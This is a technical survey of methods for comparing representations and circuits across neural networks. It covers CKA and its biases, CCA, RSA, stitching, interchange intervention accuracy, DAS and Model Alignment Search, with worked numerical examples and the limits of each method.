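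Matched features from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Their RSA score was only 0.195, but random pairing gave almost zero. The matched features are therefore arranged more alike than expected by chance, although the low RSA score suggests that the distances between them differ considerably between the two models. Groups of features for related concepts also scored well. In two Pythia models, 24 matched emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

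These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared keyword among their most activating tokens, and features that had the same partner as another feature. About 20% of pairs typically remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models. The filters remove many spurious matches, but they also favour pairs that are already alike. For the baseline, they shuffled the partners within the filtered set, which tests whether the pairing matters but not how much of the two dictionaries corresponds.

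Correlation can also miss features that have the same meaning but fire on different tokens. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each feature as a distribution over the contexts that activate it, in a reference space shared by both SAEs. It then matches features by how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. This worked better than comparing only the distributions' average positions, which can be the same for very different features. For example, a feature that fires on very hot and very cold weather could have the same average position as one that fires on mild weather.

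## Centered kernel alignment and other whole-layer measures

Researchers can compare two whole layers by giving both the same inputs and scoring how similarly the layers arrange those inputs relative to one another. This addresses the second level of sameness, whether two findings involve the same representation. The comparison doesn't require matching individual features or neurons, and the layers can have different sizes, so researchers often use it for separately trained models. The most popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proposed for this purpose.

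### How CKA works

Suppose we run the same n prompts through two models. X holds the activations of a layer in the first model, with one row per prompt and one column per neuron, and Y does the same for a layer in the second model. We first subtract each column's mean, so that only differences between prompts count. Then we do the following:

1. Within each layer, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of prompts. This gives two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
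2. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add up the results. The sum is large if pairs of prompts that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.
3. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that identical tables score 1.

CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors. The sum in step 2 equals ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The sizes of the tables equal ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, which gives the usual formula:

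CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The two-neuron networks of Geiger and colleagues are a quick test of CKA. In the network without the rotation, the hidden neurons are uncorrelated over the four possible inputs after centring, and XᵀX is the identity matrix, with norm √2. The other network has the same four points rotated by 20 degrees, so YᵀY is also the identity. YᵀX is a rotation matrix with entries of ±0.94 and ±0.34, whose squares add up to 2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2), or 1, although the two networks differ in which neurons carry the first input.

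The "kernel" is the similarity function in step 1. Linear CKA uses the dot product, but other functions are possible, such as one that decreases with distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that these two kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and most later studies use the linear version.

### What each measure ignores

CKA ignores any rotation of either layer, which includes renumbering the neurons, and it ignores uniform scaling. It doesn't ignore unequal scaling, in which some directions are stretched more than others. Rewriting the formula in terms of principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activations vary) shows why:

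CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the variance of the first layer along its i-th principal component, μⱼ is the variance of the second layer along its j-th, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between these two components across prompts. Each squared correlation has a weight proportional to λᵢμⱼ, so a signal with three times the standard deviation of another in both layers gets 81 times the weight.

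Four older measures handle scale differently:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons in each layer that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average correlation, so every pair counts equally.
- SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA.
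- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works as it does for SAE features, but correlates the distances between inputs.
- Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains, min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

The table shows which changes to a layer leave each score the same.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Adding one vector to every activation | Any invertible linear map |
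|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same directions |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

RSA's invariances depend on the distance used to compare activation patterns, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Many neuroscience studies use one minus the correlation between two patterns, and with that distance even a rotation can change the score. Researchers can also make Procrustes distance ignore scaling and added vectors by centring both layers and dividing each by its norm.

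The argument for weighting directions by their variance is that the highest-variance directions are the most consistent across networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. The paper also tested whether each measure could find the corresponding layer in another network of the same architecture. For ten-layer image classifiers, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while no version of CCA or SVCCA exceeded 15.1%. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best, so the test gives less reason to prefer CKA for language models.

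The same experiments show that a small part of a layer can produce a high score. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, two image classifiers shared a subspace of only about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes they had to distinguish. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the common measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in random seed learn similar representations.

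### A high score without the relevant signal, and a low score with it

Suppose two layers share a signal with standard deviation 3, and each also has its own signal with standard deviation 1, unrelated to the other layer's. The variances in each layer are 9 and 1. If each matrix product is divided by the number of prompts, ‖YᵀX‖² is 9² = 81, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √(9² + 1²) = √82. CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99.

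If the shared signal is prompt length and the task depends only on the smaller signal, the two layers have nothing relevant to the task in common. CKA can still be high when the shared signal is only moderately larger, because the weights depend on the fourth power of the standard deviation. If the larger signal's standard deviation is twice the smaller one's, CKA is 16/17, or about 0.94.

The opposite failure occurs when two layers carry exactly the same signals at different scales. Take 100 uncorrelated signals with a standard deviation of 1 in both layers, then multiply one of them by a factor a in the second layer only. Now

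CKA = (a² + 99) / (10 √(a⁴ + 99)).

The CKA between the two layers is 1 when a = 1, 0.80 when a = 3 and 0.20 when a = 10, and it approaches 0.1 as a grows. It falls because the rescaled signal comes to dominate the second layer but is only one of 100 signals in the first. A linear map would still convert either layer into the other perfectly.

| Measure | One large shared signal, different small ones | Same 100 signals, one scaled by 10 |
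|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Procrustes similarity is one minus half the squared distance between the layers, after both are centred and scaled to a norm of 1. It is less extreme than CKA because it sums the layers' shared covariances rather than their squares. CCA handles both cases better, but like any measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps, it needs more prompts than dimensions.

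A researcher who reports both CKA and CCA can at least tell which problem to suspect. If CKA is high and CCA is low, the agreement is concentrated in a few large directions. In the opposite case, the layers may hold the same information at different scales.

### Too few prompts or neurons

The usual estimate of CKA is too high when the layers have many dimensions and the researcher uses few prompts. The diagonals of the two tables hold each prompt's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so they raise the score even if the layers are unrelated. In a high-dimensional layer, the activations for different prompts can also be nearly perpendicular. The diagonal entries are then much larger than the rest in both tables, so the tables look alike.

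Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random data. For two layers that both have d dimensions, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1).

With 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, two unrelated layers would score 0.88 on 100 prompts, 0.61 on 500 and 0.07 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these chance scores. If the variance were spread evenly over 60 dimensions, the score on 500 prompts would be 0.11.

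The remedy is to leave out the diagonals. Let K and L be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their i-th rows, and k and l the sums of all their entries. The corrected version of the sum in step 2 is

S(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2/(n − 2) · Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ + kl/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)),

where the last two terms in the brackets take care of the centring. Debiased CKA is S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) · S(L, L)). Its value for unrelated layers is close to 0, and it can be slightly negative.

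Murphy and colleagues show how much this can matter. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. After shuffling, ordinary CKA was just as high for MEG recordings and only slightly lower for fMRI. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data, and in the correct order only the fMRI recordings had a small positive score. Most of the apparent similarity therefore had nothing to do with which image a person was looking at. Shuffling the prompts is just as easy with language models and would reveal the same problem.

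Sampling only some of the neurons causes the opposite bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the full layers. In one of their simulations, two populations represent the inputs identically in 300 dimensions, so the true CKA is 1. With 200 neurons sampled from each, the formula predicts a score of 0.40. Their estimator removes most of this bias by also leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself.

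Neuroscientists can't avoid this problem, because they record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Interpretability researchers can usually record a whole layer, and then they need only the correction for prompts. But if they save 50 random neurons per layer to reduce storage, and the layers have 60 effective dimensions, two identical layers would score about 0.46.

Even the corrected scores retain a small bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and analyse a related measure that has one. Centered kernel distance (CKD) subtracts one table from the other instead of calculating their cosine:

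CKD² = S(K, K) + S(L, L) − 2S(K, L).

For this measure, each table is first divided by the number of neurons, and the first two terms also need the correction for sampled neurons. With M prompts and N₁ and N₂ neurons, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. If the layers clearly differ, four times as many prompts and neurons halve the bound on the standard error. The rate doesn't worsen with more complex inputs, which is useful for text and natural images.

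Unlike CKA, CKD depends on scale. If one layer is an exact copy of another with every activation doubled, CKA is 1 but CKD is greater than zero. CKD also doesn't correct for the dominance of large directions. When both tables are scaled to the same unit size, CKD² equals 2(1 − CKA), so the layers that share only the large signal still look almost identical, with a squared distance of 0.02. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD is easier to estimate, not that it is better in general.

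### Outliers and shifted groups of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that they could often manipulate CKA easily without substantially changing how the models behave, for example by moving a subset of the inputs.

Suppose two unrelated layers each contain 100 independent signals with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical activation is about 10 units from the centre. Shifting the activations for the same tenth of the prompts by 20 units along one direction in each layer adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36 to that direction and raises CKA from 0 to 36²/(37² + 99), or 0.88. If the two layers are identical to begin with and the shift is made in only one of them, CKA falls from 1 to 0.26. Neither change affects the model's output if the direction has no effect on later layers.

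Groups like these can arise naturally. In many language models, the activation at the first token is far larger than at other positions, so a comparison that pools all positions could mostly reflect that difference. IOI prompts written in two templates might also form two clusters in both models. Subtracting each group's mean before calculating CKA removes the effect.

A single outlier can also raise CKA. With 1,000 prompts and the same unrelated layers, moving one prompt by 100 units in both layers would raise ordinary CKA from about 0.09 to about 0.5. Debiased CKA would stay close to 0, because a lone outlier raises the score mainly through its dot product with itself. Debiasing doesn't help with a shifted group, because its members also have large dot products with one another.

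### When similar representations imply similar function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The result depends on how they define the two terms, and layers can still score 0.99 without sharing the signal a task needs.

Under one definition, two layers are functionally similar for a task if, once you know either layer's activations, the other's tell you nothing more about the correct answer. They are representationally similar if the same holds for the input itself. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for any task whose answer depends only on the input, since neither layer has information about the input that the other lacks. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because two layers can both contain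 the answer to a task while keeping different irrelevant details, such as the font of a digit in one and its position in the other.

The proof also holds for "usable" information, the information a limited predictor can extract. With linear predictors, for example, two layers are representationally similar if a linear map can reconstruct each from the other. A more flexible set of predictors can only make layers look more alike. The layers with 100 shared signals are identical under linear maps, but they differ if only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed.

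In these definitions, "similar" means perfectly equivalent, as Almudévar and Ortega state in a footnote. The layers with a CKA of 0.99 aren't equivalent in this sense. A linear map can reconstruct 90% of the variance in one from the other, but the missing 10% is the signal the task uses. The theorem would apply if CKA were exactly 1, because each layer would then be a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other, apart from a constant vector, but it gives no guarantee at 0.99.

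Near-perfect scores did better in their experiments. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, and measured functional similarity by stitching (connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another). As the reconstruction score approached 1, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. CKA tracked the reconstruction score closely, with an R² of 0.94, though they tested this only in simple networks without convolutions. Many pairs with low representational similarity also worked well when stitched, as the theory allows.

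These results may not carry over to circuits in language models. Training an image classifier on one task is likely to make the information for that task a large part of its activations. A language model's residual stream carries information for many tasks at once, so the signal for any one task may be a small part of the total. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers, and they describe CKA as only an empirical proxy for what their theory measures.

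### Networks with the same function and almost no similarity

A low CKA is even weaker evidence of a difference in function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have a CKA close to zero. Both networks use two uncorrelated signals of equal size. The first has M neurons that all carry signal 1 and one neuron that carries signal 2. The second has one neuron for signal 1 and M neurons for signal 2. Each network divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so the next layer receives the same values in both. The variances of the two signals are M and 1 in the first network and 1 and M in the second, so

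CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

This is 0.20 with 10 copies and 0.02 with 100. The networks are also related by an exact linear map. Real networks are unlikely to contain 100 copies of a neuron, but scaling a neuron's activation has the same effect as copying the neuron. If a neuron uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying its activation by √10 and dividing its outgoing weights by √10 changes CKA as much as making 10 copies does, without changing the network's output.

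This example is a side result in a paper that mostly argues for convergence. Its main theorems concern networks with no redundant neurons that solve a task hard enough to need all of them. If a linear map relates two such networks at two adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match, apart from order and scale. Under some further conditions, a linear match at the final layer forces the earlier layers to match too. In transformers, the neuron result applies to the MLP blocks but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. A corresponding result applies to attention heads.

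It is unclear how far trained language models meet these conditions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found counterparts for only 1% to 5% of neurons in models trained from different seeds. If the theorems applied closely to those models, most neurons should have had counterparts. The models may contain many redundant neurons, or the relationship between their layers may not be close enough to linear.

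For networks that meet the conditions, Yamins and Nayebi propose a corrected CKA that counts each distinct signal once and weights them all equally. It would equal 1 for the networks with copied neurons. The correction requires identifying redundant neurons, which is much harder in a real model than in a constructed example.

They also prove that a very high CKA implies that rotating, scaling and shifting one layer closely reconstructs the other. This guarantee weakens quickly as the score drops below 1. For the two layers with a CKA of 0.99, it ensures only that such a map reconstructs at least 80% of the variance, so the reconstruction could still lack the task's signal. They write that "low raw CKA by itself proves little".

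### Using CKA on a circuit

A circuit normally uses only part of a layer's activations, so a whole-layer score gives little evidence about it. Two models could represent the names, grammar and word positions in the IOI prompts in the same way, and differ only in whether they represent which name occurs twice. If that distinction accounts for a small share of the variance, CKA would be high even though the circuit depends on it. The models could also represent the distinction in the same way but have a low CKA because an unrelated signal is larger in one of them.

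CKA becomes more informative when a researcher restricts it to the activations that the circuit uses:

1. Choose prompts that vary what the circuit is supposed to represent, such as which name is repeated, and keep everything else as constant as possible or subtract the mean of each template.
2. Keep only the relevant activations, for example the outputs of the circuit's attention heads or the coordinates in a subspace found with DAS.
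3. Calculate debiased CKA, and compare it with the score for shuffled prompts and for other heads or subspaces of the same size.

If the circuit uses a single direction in each layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two signals across prompts. This gives the right result in all the examples above. The small signals in the layers that scored 0.99 have a correlation of 0. Each of the 100 shared signals has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, whatever its scale, and so do the signals in the networks with copied neurons.

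Restricted CKA can also compare subspaces from separately trained models, which principal angles can't do unless the researcher first aligns the activation spaces. But it shows only that both subspaces carry the same information, not that later layers use it. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the value along the least-squares probe's direction predicted a person's year of birth well, but swapping it did not change the model's answer. If two models each had such a direction, the CKA between the two directions would be close to 1.

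## Exchanging activations between models and runs

Researchers test whether later layers use the information in an activation by inserting it into another run or another model and checking how the output changes. These swaps address the third level of sameness, which is whether two findings have the same causal role. They usually need a map between two sets of activations, and researchers train that map to make the swap succeed. A good score can therefore come from what the networks have in common or from what the map has learned.

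### Model stitching

A researcher stitches two networks together by freezing both and training only a small layer, usually a linear map plus a constant vector, that connects the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. If the stitched network performs about as well as the network that supplied the later layers, the two networks' activations are compatible at that point.

The score depends on what the map learns to match. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare three objectives from earlier work:

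- Hard label matching trains the map to produce correct answers.
- Soft label matching trains it to reproduce the second network's own outputs.
- Direct matching trains it to reproduce the second network's activations at the join.

Hard label matching is lenient because the map can use any information that predicts the answer, while direct matching is strict because it penalises even differences that would not affect the later layers' output.

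Two networks can stitch well even if they rely on different evidence. Smith and colleagues reported this problem in 2025, and Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced it with classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. One classifier learned from ordinary photographs, and another learned from copies with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The pixel classifier did little better than chance on images without the pixel. The researchers joined its early layers to the later layers of the ordinary classifier, and trained and tested the map between them on images with the pixel. At deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the ordinary classifier under all three objectives. A likely reason is that both networks have sorted the images into ten groups by those layers, so the map only has to convert one set of group labels into the other.

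Their remedy, invariance-aware stitching, tests whether images that look the same to the first network also look the same to the second:

1. Record the first network's activation at the join for a training image.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the first network produces almost the same activation.
3. Train the map on these synthetic images instead of the originals, with the second network's response to them as the target.
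4. Test the stitched network on real images.

A synthetic cat image made for the pixel classifier can contain little more than the right coloured pixel. The ordinary classifier doesn't respond to it as a cat, so the map learns the wrong conversion. Agreement between these two networks fell to chance, while agreement between networks that differed only in their random seed fell much less. Hard label matching kept its high scores, as expected, because its targets don't come from the second network.

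The map can also use cues that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a classifier trained on other classes to the same later layers, again using images with telltale pixels. The map learned to use the pixels, although neither network was trained on images containing them. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced this effect. It also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause errors). An earlier stitching study had found these two kinds of classifier to be similar.

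These results all come from image classifiers. Step 2 would be harder with text, because tokens can't change gradually. Athanasiadis and colleagues also had no independent measure of functional similarity, so they judged each method by whether its scores matched reasonable expectations.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Stitching replaces a whole activation, whereas an interchange intervention can replace only the part thought to hold one variable, and a hypothesised algorithm predicts the result. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If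 the hypothesis is correct, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would not settle the matter. Each number in the second input is three larger than its counterpart, so swapping any two of them gives 12. A source input of (4, 7, 2) is more informative:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
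| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 5 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 8 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| The whole answer | 15 | 13 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted output, measured over many pairs of inputs. It needs a chance baseline because some swaps should leave the output unchanged. If all three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, x + y is the same in both inputs 6.7% of the time, so a location with no effect would have an IIA of 6.7%.

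The baseline is much higher when there are only two possible answers. The two-neuron network from the start of this report, whose output is positive only when both inputs are 1, has 16 possible pairs of inputs. Swapping the first input should change the answer in only four of them:

| What the researcher swaps | IIA, all 16 pairs | IIA, the 4 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0% |
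| Neuron 1 | 94% | 75% |
| The rotated direction | 100% | 100% |

Of the 16 swaps, only the earlier swap of neuron 1 from (1, 1) into (0, 1) fails. The resulting IIA of 94% could easily be mistaken for a near-perfect match, so researchers should also report the score for just the swaps that ought to change the answer.

### How DAS learns a rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions like the rotated one by gradient descent. The procedure is as follows:

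1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the frozen network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and undo the rotation.
4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
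5. Adjust R to reduce the error, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that selects the first k coordinates. The researcher normally has to try different values of k for each variable. Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation.

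In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues tested it on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the two pairs have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). They compared three algorithms that all solve the task but use different intermediate variables. With 16 neurons per layer and k = 8, the IIAs were:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
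| Both equalities, w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only the identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the first layer appears to represent the equalities but not the identity of w. The best search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities in layer 1. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for training. But this applies to every row, so it can't explain the differences between them.

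A perfect IIA doesn't show that the layer has already computed the variable. Suppose an adding network stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them all in one later step. Swapping along the direction for x + y from a run on (4, 7, 2) into a run on (1, 2, 3) changes the neurons to 5, 6 and 3. The output is 14, which matches the predicted 4 + 7 + 3. Swaps along the direction for y + z also succeed every time. The network therefore passes the tests for adding x and y first and for adding y and z first, although it adds all three numbers at once.

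Geiger and colleagues check for this by training a second rotation to extract the variable's inputs from its subspace. In the equality network, the second rotation could not extract the identity of w from the subspace for w = x (IIA of 0.51), which suggests that the layer represents the relation itself. They also tested BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other (IIA of 1.00), but the second rotation recovered word identity from it (IIA of up to 0.98), so the subspace may only store both words for a later comparison.

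### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between networks. Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns a separate rotation for each network, so that the same coordinates hold the same variable in both. In the main task, a network reads a series of object tokens followed by a trigger token, and must then output one response token per object and stop. To compare how two networks represent the count, a researcher does the following:

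1. Run the source network on two objects and the target network on five, and take a hidden activation from each.
2. Rotate each activation with its own network's matrix.
3. Copy the first k coordinates from the source to the target, and undo the target's rotation.
4. Let the target network continue. If the swap transferred the count, it should output two responses instead of five.
5. Train both rotations on swaps in four directions: from each network to the other, and between two runs of each network.
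6. Measure IIA on new swaps, and report the lowest of the four scores.

Swaps within each network help keep the count separate from unrelated information. MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching. To compare ten networks in both directions, MAS uses 10 rotations, whereas stitching uses 90 maps.

Grant compared MAS with RSA and CKA on networks that solved the counting task with over 99.99% accuracy. Some were GRUs, recurrent networks that pass a hidden state from one token to the next, and others were two-layer transformers. MAS transferred behaviour between GRUs that differed only in their random seed, using either the hidden states or the input embeddings. RSA gave the embeddings a low score, partly because it used rank correlation. With Pearson's correlation, the score was close to its maximum.

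The hidden states of GRUs and transformers looked more alike under CKA and RSA than under MAS, which gave a low IIA. The GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, while the transformer recalculates the count from earlier tokens at every step. Changing the transformer's activation at one position therefore has no lasting effect on its behaviour.

Both results could be correct, because the two networks may arrange inputs by count in a similar way even though only the GRU depends on the particular activation that MAS replaces. A low MAS score would then show a difference in causal role rather than in representation. For networks that recalculate the count, Grant describes a stepwise version of MAS that swaps activations at every position up to a chosen point.

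MAS is also stricter than stitching. Between GRUs, MAS needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour well, while stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2 (its outputs span only two dimensions). Stitching replaces the target's whole activation, so the map only has to output one activation that produces each behaviour. A MAS swap leaves some of the target's coordinates in place and has to work alongside them. Stitching can also use information that the source network itself doesn't use.

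Choosing which variable to align also lets researchers compare networks that perform different tasks. Grant trained GRUs on chains of additions and subtractions in which the first number gives the length of the chain. The object count in the counting networks aligned well with the number of operations remaining in the arithmetic networks, and less well with their running total. When Grant restricted the running total to 1 to 10, the same range as the remaining operations, its score rose considerably but stayed below the score for remaining operations. The range of values therefore accounted for much of the initial difference, and only the rest suggests that the networks represent the two kinds of number differently.

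The one experiment with language models is less conclusive. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text, with three seeds for each. Toxic models had a higher IIA with one another than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models had about the same IIA with both kinds. MAS might eventually help diagnose harmful models, as Grant proposes, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it can.

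### The subspace patching illusion

A swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A network with one input, x, and three neurons shows how it works:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 follows the input but doesn't affect the output, and neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0. We can swap the value along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This splits the difference of 4 equally between the two neurons, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the input.

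The swap works for every pair of inputs, although the direction doesn't involve neuron 3. One run of DAS could return neuron 3 and another could return this direction. Both would have an IIA of 100%, but the cosine between them would be 0. Makelov and colleagues show that the problem also affects multidimensional subspaces, including in the IOI task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this standard. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

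The two-neuron network supports the first objection. Its output depends only on h₁ + h₂, so the correct direction for the first input, (0.94, 0.34), has a component that the output ignores. Removing that component leaves the direction (1, 1), which carries the whole answer instead of the first input. A swap along (1, 1) from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.52, but the output should be positive. An ignored component alone therefore doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

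A better warning sign is an activation that no real input would produce. Swapping the first input's value from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) along the correct direction gives exactly the activations for (1, 1). In the three-neuron network, by contrast, the swap sets neuron 2 to a value it never otherwise takes. Researchers can check whether swapped activations stay within the normal range, but this may also flag some valid swaps, because they can combine values that rarely occur together.

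### Maps that do the computation themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. These tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects, and the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables need not be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that, at each layer, every input has a distinct activation and every possible output has some activation that produces it.

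The adding network illustrates why. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs, each with its own activation. An unrestricted map can convert each activation into a two-part code, with the value of x + y in one part and an identifier for the input in the other. A swap replaces the first part, which usually creates a combination that no real input has. The map can then convert this combination into any unused activation that makes the later layers output the predicted answer. This takes a table of only 19,000 entries, one for each combination of the 19 possible values of x + y and the 1,000 identifiers, and it works whether or not the network calculates x + y.

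Sutter and colleagues also showed that neural networks can learn such maps in practice. They used invertible networks as the maps and tested Pythia models on IOI, with a variable for the order in which the names appear. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before and after that point. With linear maps, the IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

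The apparent location of a variable also depended on whether the map was assumed to be linear. On the equality task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

The theorem doesn't make ordinary DAS meaningless, since DAS allows only rotations. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn one from limited data. But a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

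Linear maps can create similarity too. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted linear maps from different models' representations to the same set of human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Before fitting, correlations between the models' representations were typically 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting made the representations much more alike by removing much of what distinguished them.

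### Checks on a successful swap

One safeguard is to try several types of map, from single neurons to rotations to small non-linear networks, and report the IIA for each. If only the most flexible map succeeds, the map itself is probably doing some of the computation. Even a rotation is very flexible in a wide layer. It has 120 adjustable parameters in 16 dimensions but nearly 295,000 in 768.

A control with an untrained network helps measure what that freedom contributes. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it did no better than chance in small ones, but its IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They take this to confirm that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The result also shows that a wide random network contains enough structure for DAS to exploit, so the trained network's score should be compared with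 that of a random network of the same width. The non-linear maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models would fail this control.

An IIA above the network's ordinary accuracy on the task is another warning sign, because it suggests that the map itself has learned to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found such IIAs even with linear maps.

Researchers should also test the map on new inputs and choose those inputs carefully. The non-linear maps for IOI worked on new sentences, but their IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, a failure that an ordinary random split would have missed.

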